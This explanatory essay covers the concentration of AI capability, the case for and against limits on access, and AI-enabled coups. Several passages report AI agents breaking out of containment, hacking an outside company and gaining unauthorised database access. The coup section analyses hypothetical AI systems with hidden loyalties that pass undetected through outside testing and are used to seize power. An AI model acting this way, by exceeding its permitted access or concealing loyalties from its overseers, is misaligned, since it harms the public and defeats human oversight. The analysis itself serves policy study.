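# Concentration of AI Capability: Power Risks, Limits on Access and the Case For and Against Competition

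## Kinds of concentration, and why competition is normally favoured

Concentration of AI capability means that a few actors, mostly large companies, hold the strongest artificial intelligence. This gives them power over everyone else, but spreading a dangerous ability among many people allows any one of them to misuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, concludes that neither arrangement is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether other people can contest the decisions of those in charge and hold them to account.

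A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier developers usually keep a model on servers they own or rent, and sell access to it. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

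The American developer Anthropic faced the dilemma in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared more large-scale cyberattacks and was giving the model only to selected firms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. When it later widened the programme, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it also left one private company to decide which organisations' defenders received it.

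How far insiders pull ahead of outsiders under such a restriction depends on who can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, gives the expected gap between a privileged actor and a poorly resourced one as q(p − r), where q is the usefulness of the withheld model and p and r are their respective chances of obtaining an equivalent by some date. If, for illustration, p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, restriction leaves a gap of 0.7q. Release closes that gap by adding 0.8q to the weaker actor's expected capability and only 0.1q to the stronger one's. But release also increases the total capability in the world, including what criminals can use to do harm, so it can increase overall danger even as it narrows the gap.

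Whether that trade is worth making depends on how catastrophes happen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) contrasts two possible worlds. In the first, a single misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is enough for disaster, so the spread of frontier capability is alarming. In the second, the defences of many well-behaved systems add up, so the spread may be protective.

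### Capability, market share and political power

People who complain of "concentration" in AI can mean several things. One is capability concentration, in which a few actors hold the strongest AI abilities, whatever their share of sales. Anthropic was an example in early 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to put on general sale, though it had only a small share of the consumer market. In February its Claude chatbot drew 3.3 percent of worldwide web traffic to AI chatbots, against 61.7 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. By late April Claude's share was 6.0 percent, according to PPC Land. Web visits understate Anthropic's business, since Claude sells much better to companies than to consumers.

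Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the sales or inputs in a market, and it can outlast a technical lead. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a little over a year before. On a leaderboard where people rate competing answers to their own requests, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. Yet three months later, in February 2025, ChatGPT still had 75.7 percent of chatbot traffic, because OpenAI had arrived first and users are slow to switch. Users did eventually switch, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Google gained most of the share ChatGPT lost.

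Political power, the ability to make others comply, requires neither a model nor customers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. Anthropic could object but had to comply, so a government that had neither built nor sold the models kept them off the market for more than two weeks.

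One form of concentration can produce another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a dominant firm has both the means and the incentive to seek political influence, which then strengthens its hold on the market. Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism specific to AI, in which a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster. Its lead in capability may therefore widen until it becomes a monopoly, and if AI could perform any cognitive work, the market would be the whole economy. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also includes routes to power outside the market, through the seizure of control over AI systems by policy, force or coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear that a country which alone possessed AI better than humans at most cognitive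 tasks could impose its preferences on other countries indefinitely, but it calls the technical possibility deeply uncertain.

None of these links is automatic, and whoever asserts one should bear the burden of proof. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow. An account of how it leads to catastrophe has to explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

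### Who builds, who hosts, who decides

Even when AI capability is clearly concentrated in a few developers, they may not control how it is used. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates the development of AI, the provision of AI services, and control over what the systems do. A handful of companies could build all the leading models but license them to hundreds of hosts, or a handful of hosts could serve billions of users who each decide what tasks to set. In the most extreme case of centralised control, every major AI system would take orders from one person, such as the US president.

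Barnett judged in October 2024 that development was becoming concentrated, provision was consolidating, and control was fairly diffuse. Later data fit this pattern. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by OECD.AI, found that three websites reached essentially all users of chatbot sites in the 37 countries it covered, while the share of the population using such sites rose from about 18 to 28 percent in a year. AI can therefore be correctly described as highly concentrated or as decentralised, depending on whether the speaker means development, provision or control.

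The distinction matters for safety. One common fear is that the world's powerful AIs might act together toward a single goal that humans do not share. Barnett points out that this presupposes concentrated control. If millions of people adapt and direct their own systems toward different ends, a unified takeover becomes less plausible, even if only a few firms built the underlying models.

An obvious objection is that whoever runs the servers can cut users off. The usual answer is that hosts need their customers. Amazon could in principle interfere with every server it rents out, but doing so would wreck its business, and it is also bound by contracts and law. That answer works in ordinary times, but it is weaker when a government gives the order, as in June 2026, when customers lost access all at once to a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It would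 also weaken if a developer came to gain more from using its systems privately than from renting them out. Users of a hosted model therefore have control that others can revoke, while users who have downloaded an open-weight model keep theirs, for better or worse.

Directing a chatbot is also very different from having a say in how companies and governments run AI. GovAI's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* distinguishes democratising the use of AI from democratising its development, benefits and governance. Progress on use has been fast, but that is little evidence of progress on the other three.

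### The economic case for competition

In most markets, economists' standard remedy for concentration is more competition. The economist Diane Coyle writes in The Japan Times (2022) that any economist asked whether competition is always a good thing will answer with a resounding yes. Firms that must win customers cut prices, improve their service and invent things. Stucke (2013), in *Is competition always good?*, also credits competition with wider choice, higher productivity and moral virtues such as individual initiative and free association.

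Competition has so far made AI models better and cheaper. Korinek and Vipra record that in the 20 months after GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI issued seven updates, often just after a rival had taken the top of the leaderboard. The models became more than three times as fast, could take in 16 times as much text, and cost 92 percent less per unit of output. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until no margin remains. Meta, a late entrant, gave its Llama models away as open weights, so competition had in effect pushed the price of a model to zero.

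Competition also protects people from having to accept one party's terms. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls it "private governance" when a firm's contracts and technical choices work like public rules because the people affected cannot negotiate. A provider's terms may determine what research a university can do with a model, or whose account the provider suspends. Marciniak thinks the risk is greatest when a service is important to social or economic life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. Rivals make a provider easy to replace, but they may do little about opacity, especially if several apparently separate products depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

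### When competition works

The case for competition rests on conditions that economists often leave unstated. Stucke takes two from Irving Fisher, an American economist writing more than a century ago: individuals must be the best judges of what serves them, and their interests must line up with the collective interest.

Competition can fail buyers whose judgement is poor. Stucke's example is the credit card, where firms compete to exploit customers who overestimate their own willpower. In other markets, buyers cannot see what they are getting. A Cato Institute review of *Competition Overdose*, a book by Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, mentions "lemon markets" for cars, in which buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will not pay extra for soundness, so sellers of good cars withdraw. AI buyers can judge some qualities of a model but not others, and competition rewards the ones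 they can judge. People can compare two answers to a question they understand, which is how the leaderboards work, but they can hardly tell whether a model has put a security flaw into a long program or how it would behave under pressure from an attacker.

Fisher's other condition fails when there is an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price therefore does not reflect. Marciniak gives physical examples. Data centres compete with new housing for scarce grid capacity in parts of London, and their cooling has set off conflicts over water in Santiago. Misuse of a model also harms outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack but had no part in the attacker's subscription. Outsiders can benefit too, as when Mythos Preview finds a flaw in open-source code and the repair protects everyone who runs it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023),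 in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show in a formal model that firms adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the social damage it causes.

The case for competition also assumes that mistakes can be reversed. Markets improve products by trial and error, as bad products lose money and disappear and other firms make better ones. This works only if society survives the error and can withdraw the product. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when society learns about a technology's risks only over time, it is best to adopt the technology gradually. They also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly.

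Monopoly is not necessarily better when these conditions fail. A sole supplier has no more reason than a competitive one to pay for harm to strangers, and its customers cannot switch to a rival. But more competitors will not fix the problem by themselves, so Stucke leaves open two remedies, government regulation and private agreements among competitors that antitrust law would normally forbid.

### Four positions

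Some people want access limits on AI, meaning rules or practices that restrict who may obtain powerful compute or models, because they fear misuse if many people have them. Others are more afraid of what a few holders could do to everyone else with exclusive control of the strongest systems. People in the antitrust tradition want more competitors; *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* connects concentrated markets in chips, cloud computing, models and applications to economic, security, social and political problems. Still others want to restrain competition between developers because they think rivalry makes each of them less careful.

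A person can hold several of these views together, because they concern different parts of the industry and different dangers. Someone might want many more chip makers and cloud providers, but also a strict limit on who can use a model that finds zero-day flaws. Anthropic restricts its own models and accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it insists on a transparent process grounded in law, which reflects another form of the worry about exclusive power. Korinek and Vipra recommend measures to keep the market competitive now, but concede that society may have to give up some of that competition if AI comes to pose serious safety risks. The positions are hardest to combine on open weights, because publishing a frontier model creates new competitors but also ends any limit on access to it.

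## The case for limiting access to powerful compute and models

Supporters of access limits argue that the more dangerous an AI ability is, the fewer people should have it. Some abilities could let one person or a small group cause mass harm. A fraction of the people who have such an ability will misuse it or be careless with it, so on this view, limiting it to fewer people lowers the risk. Defenders cannot always keep up, and nobody can take an ability back once it has spread.

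### How a few users could endanger everyone

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

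Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. In the imagined history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but scientists in other countries would find the method and somebody would publish it. If governments confiscated glass and batteries, some people would hide theirs. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few would do it out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

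The number of people who can safely hold a dangerous capability depends on how much harm each can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

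It is much less clear that AI belongs in this category. Bostrom treats the existence of any black ball as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the cyber risks are already real and biological ones may soon follow. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are serious, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The evidence so far shows that AI can help people do real damage, but not that it lets a handful of them bring down civilisation.

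The claim about defence also holds better in some fields than in others. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, although a hospital may take months to install it. Defences against disease take much longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Limiting access is therefore more useful against AI that helps design pathogens than against AI that finds software bugs, since the latter also helps the people who fix those bugs.

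Even if the danger is real, the remedy may also be dangerous. Bostrom's general solution is far stronger policing and global governance, which for some inventions would include real-time surveillance of everyone. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that anyone who looks for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unnoticed harms. Bostrom concedes that his considerations alone would not settle the policy question. He also proposes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Most proposals for limiting access to AI resemble these narrower measures.

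### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of N holders independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 2 percent, that probability is 2 percent for one holder, 9.6 percent for five and 64 percent for fifty.

Wide access to powerful compute and models can lead to harm even if everyone who has it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish their work. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each can publish alone. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic scientist's estimate, and the more scientists there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

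Suppose that publication would be harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the error in a typical estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single scientist wrongly publishes 16 percent of the time. If any one of five scientists can publish alone, the chance of wrongful publication rises to 58 percent, but if the five need a majority vote, it falls to 3 percent. Developers with similar models are like the five scientists who can each act alone when they consider releasing the weights, because one release makes the capability public whatever the others decide.

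The unilateralist's curse arises when many people can each act alone. People often cite it as a reason to keep dangerous technology in few hands, but the majority-vote result supports sharing the decision, because having many people contribute to the judgement helps. One developer deciding by itself what to release loses that benefit. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of five people can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and useful work is withheld.

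The figure of 64 percent for fifty holders also depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly, including that the holders' risks are independent. If all fifty run the same model and it has a hidden fault, they may fail together. If half of each holder's 2 percent risk comes from a shared fault and half is its own, the chance that at least one of the fifty fails is about 40 percent. If the whole risk is shared, that chance stays at 2 percent however many holders there are. Limiting access does not reduce the shared part, because a sole holder would face it too.

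Holders also differ greatly in how careful they are. Suppose forty-five of the fifty are careful, with a 0.1 percent risk each, and five are reckless, with a 10 percent risk each. The combined risk is 44 percent. Excluding the five reckless holders lowers it to 4 percent, while excluding all forty-five careful ones lowers it only to 41 percent. Who is excluded therefore matters far more than how many, and a crude limit could shut out almost everyone while adding very little safety.

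Established holders of powerful models are not necessarily careful with them. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. This happened without anyone having to leak or steal a model, so restrictions on outsiders would not have prevented it.

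The arithmetic also leaves out any defensive benefit from wider access. Additional holders may find and repair flaws, which lowers the chance that anyone else can exploit them. Going from five holders to fifty leaves the total risk at 9.6 percent if this defence cuts each holder's risk to a tenth, from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. Any larger cut makes wider access the safer choice. A cut that large seems possible for ordinary software, where one repair can protect every user, but it is hard to see how it could happen with a pathogen that has no vaccine.

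If the 2 percent is an annual risk, the cumulative risk from a single holder also reaches 64 percent after fifty years. Limiting access gives people more time, and how much that helps depends on what they do with it.

### The instruments and whom they exclude

The fullest case for treating AI like weapons technology is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. States have kept fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons away from most terrorists, and the three want a similar policy for AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would guard model weights against theft, and safeguards would stop customers from using hosted models for attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think even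 rivals such as the United States and China could support this, since neither wants terrorists to be able to use AI for attacks.

Advanced chips are like uranium in that they are physical objects that few factories can make. But every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a developer needs a large number of chips only once, to train the model. After that, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability also shrinks each year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Controls on chips therefore have to work together with controls on models.

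*Chip export controls* require a seller to get a government licence before shipping chips above a certain performance to certain countries. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. Because these controls exclude people by location, they block Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese military, but don't block malicious users in the United States. Smugglers can evade them, and a barred company may be able to rent the same chips in a third country unless the rules cover remote use.

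*Customer checks* by cloud providers can limit access selectively. Providers confirm who is renting a large amount of compute and what they intend to do with it, as banks verify who owns an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers. Such checks exclude sanctioned organisations and people who will not identify themselves. They will miss a customer with a clean record and bad intentions, or one who divides a large job among several providers.

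*Compute thresholds* determine which models or developers must meet some further requirement, so they exclude nobody by themselves. Under *licensing*, that requirement is official permission to train or release a model. Amodei proposes something close to a licence, based on aircraft safety regulation. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but it could act only on those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. Such a rule would shut out developers whose models are unsafe and some who cannot afford the tests, which is why critics worry about its effect on smaller firms.

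Companies can also limit access without any law. A developer with *closed weights* runs the model on servers it controls, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. However, outside researchers cannot modify the model or study its internals, and organisations that cannot send their data to another company cannot use it. A single theft of the weights would end the developer's control. In a *staged release*, the developer first gives access to a small group, excluding everyone else for a while, and widens access as it learns more. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way.

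### What the Mythos restriction bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia, according to Nolan. The partners could use the model only for defensive work and were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. The model had already found flaws that included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

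Anthropic withheld all of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities to keep one of them out of circulation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 80 percent on a test of working with very long documents, compared with 38.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level questions from many disciplines, it scored 64.7 percent, compared with 53.1 percent. A historian or chemist outside the programme had to do without these gains, although neither was likely to use the model for an attack.

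The same article compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company also publicised its safety worries while withholding a model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a model also advertises it, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence.

The research group Epoch AI looked for that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This counts against the idea that Project Glasswing mainly gave defenders a head start, because defenders first need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. A working exploit does help defenders decide which bugs to fix first, but given Epoch's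 findings, the restriction probably did more good by keeping the model from attackers than by giving it to defenders.

The full restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restricted model was seven months ahead of the trend, so other developers' models might have been expected to reach the same level around November. Unless the safeguards held, the June release gave up most of Anthropic's lead over would-be attackers. How much the nine weeks improved safety depends on how many of the flaws the partners repaired in that time and how many of their users installed the repairs. A patch can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not installed it.

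After June, Anthropic stopped restricting who could use the model and instead restricted who could use it without the safeguards. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the arrangement for the next versions. Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers. This fits the arithmetic much better than the April restriction did, because the historian and the chemist get nearly everything they want and the strict limit covers only the small part of the model's ability that could do great harm. But it depends on safeguards that resist determined users and vetting that distinguishes defenders from attackers.

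Anthropic chose the recipients itself. There were sound reasons for its choices, since the partners write or run software that billions of people depend on and could repair it for everyone. All the companies Nolan lists are American, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. That does not show favouritism, because any sensible list would have included the main makers of operating systems, chips and cloud services. But a hospital or water company that was left out had nobody to appeal to, and no public body had approved the criteria. Amodei's proposal would not have changed this, because it would let government block a dangerous model but does not say who should receive early access to one.

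### Whether compute can identify the dangerous models

Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it before a model exists, while they can test a model's abilities only afterwards. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, that many operations would cost about $140 million, so the threshold leaves out criminals, universities and most start-ups.

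California's SB 53 does not restrict anyone's access to a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it and similar laws in New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It has gaps even for that purpose. Pho reported that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

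*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the company's models that bear on the 10^26 line. Radar Digital (2026) reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the year's releases from one of the world's leading developers.

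Another participant in the discussion, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more, and guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If he is right, the threshold did catch the models that caused the most concern. But he also estimated that improvements in training methods during 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. On those numbers, a developer could now build a model as capable as Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is exactly the threshold, and further improvements would bring the number needed below it.

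Each year, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers and misses more of the abilities it was meant to catch. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in a little over two years. The paper also assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, which makes it cheaper for developers to reach the threshold.

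Regulators could lower the training-compute threshold every year, but that would bring in many harmless models and the small developers who build them. They could instead base the rule on a company's total compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That is about seventy times the estimated cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, so a rule based on total spending would easily cover Anthropic even if none of its models reached the threshold. But it would miss a small company that trained one dangerous model very efficiently, or someone who stole a model.

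Another possibility is to measure the model directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and for that reason a member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called it a much better guide than compute alone. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, does not affect pretraining loss. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with no change in its loss. Amodei's proposal uses compute to decide which models need testing and test results to decide which may go on sale. This seems a better approach, as long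 as the compute threshold is low enough to include the models that matter.

The finding is more troubling for international agreements than for domestic law. A domestic regulator can demand a company's records, but countries that distrust each other would have to rely on what they can see, such as large data centres, which are hard to hide. Plan A, a proposal discussed on the forum, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, more clusters are large enough, and a project becomes easier to hide.

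Limits on compute would still constrain what people could do with a model even after it has been trained. A criminal group with stolen weights might run a few copies on rented chips, but it could not run millions of copies or carry out the experiments that developers use to find better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip controls may therefore be better at limiting how widely a hostile state or company can use advanced AI than at stopping it from having any.

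## The case that exclusive control of AI could be used to seize power

Access limits leave the strongest AI with whoever sets the limits, and nothing guarantees that those people will use it well. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the worst case, in which those people use it to take over a state. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many willing people. Davidson et al. think that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers, and that even established democracies are at risk.

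Bostrom worried about the rare person who would destroy a city. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson points out that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, but very many people want more power, and some of them already run AI companies or governments. Customer checks may keep terrorists from using a dangerous model, but they don't apply to the model's owner. Davidson considers coups a greater danger than AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he admits he has not compared the two in depth.

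### Why plotters have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Military and executive coups both need a great many people to cooperate. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on his own power one by one, filling courts and legislatures with supporters, as happened in Venezuela.

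The success of a military coup can depend more on what soldiers believe about one another than on how many of them support it. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which treats a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because nobody dares to be the first to say so.

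The army's support is not enough to hold power if the rest of the country will not cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how governments also depend on their citizens in ordinary times, to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily.

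Soldiers, officials and workers can check a ruler's power by refusing to cooperate, but AI would remove this check if it could do their jobs. A robot soldier would not hesitate to fire on a crowd for fear of hitting relatives. An AI official would carry out an order that a civil servant might have leaked to a newspaper, and a strike would achieve nothing against a ruler who could automate the strikers' work. Once in power, the ruler could even replace the supporters who helped him get there.

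The supply of such workers could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million copies (10^23 divided by 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 divided by 10^13). This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even a million obedient experts would be more than any plotter has had.

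### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

In this argument, an AI system is "loyal" to someone if it is designed to put that person's orders first. The loyalty can be open. A head of state who already commands the armed forces might say that military robots should do what the commander orders, as weapons always have. Davidson thinks US law might permit a robot army that obeyed only the president, because the framers of the Constitution had no reason to forbid one, although it would go against their intentions. Critics would point out the danger, but in a war or a close race with China, a government might dismiss them as alarmist and deploy the robots anyway. To stage a coup, the president would then need only robots that can replace soldiers, not a secret plan or a brilliant AI adviser.

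Someone outside the chain of command who wanted an AI system to be loyal to them would have to hide that loyalty. The system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for that person. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the most likely person to try this. In 2025 it would have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed. As AI takes over a company's research, fewer people can notice, and the head of the company could order its AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until a later model was designing or controlling weapons. Military inspectors who examined only the finished weapon would be too late, because the loyalty would have been introduced several generations of models earlier.

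Exclusive access lets a few people use AI abilities that nobody else can match. A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could break into an army's robots, disable some and take command of the rest. A president could use a much better AI strategist than anyone else has to find the legal loopholes, alliances and campaign messages that would let him dismantle the checks on his office while appearing to respect them.

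Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why other people would not use AI to stop the plotter. Under exclusive access, they could not, because their AI would be worse. Under open loyalty, the opposition might have AI that is just as good, but no authority to install it on the government's robots. A hidden loyalty can also create exclusive access, since a secretly loyal system could use its full ability for its master and less of it for everyone else.

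### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all of this in a hypothetical scenario. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development and the compute for it into a single programme called Project Prometheus. The project aims to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use it for national security. The government gives the project's head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

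As superintelligence comes closer, Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them. Soon the armed forces are deploying drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot countermand the order, and he declares himself head of state.

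Reeves starts out wanting to stop other people from misusing his work, a motive that many AI developers would recognise. He does not set out to become a dictator. But his coup also depends on the government making several separate mistakes. It puts one man in charge of the only project, lets him get rid of the human researchers, and then equips the whole military with that project's AI. So many things would have to go wrong that the scenario is unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

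Other scenarios in the report skip some of the links. In one, a president uses exclusive access to the best hacking tools to take over military robots that nobody had tampered with. In another, a company replaces all its employees with AI and comes to own many factories and robots. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of tiny drones to attack military and government officials.

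### What AI would have to be able to do

All these scenarios need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has yet shown that robots can replace an army's soldiers, or that AI can outmanoeuvre experienced politicians over several years or keep a country running without its workers. Davidson expects AI to become skilled at strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because it may take years to find out whether a political plan was good, whereas a program can be tested immediately.

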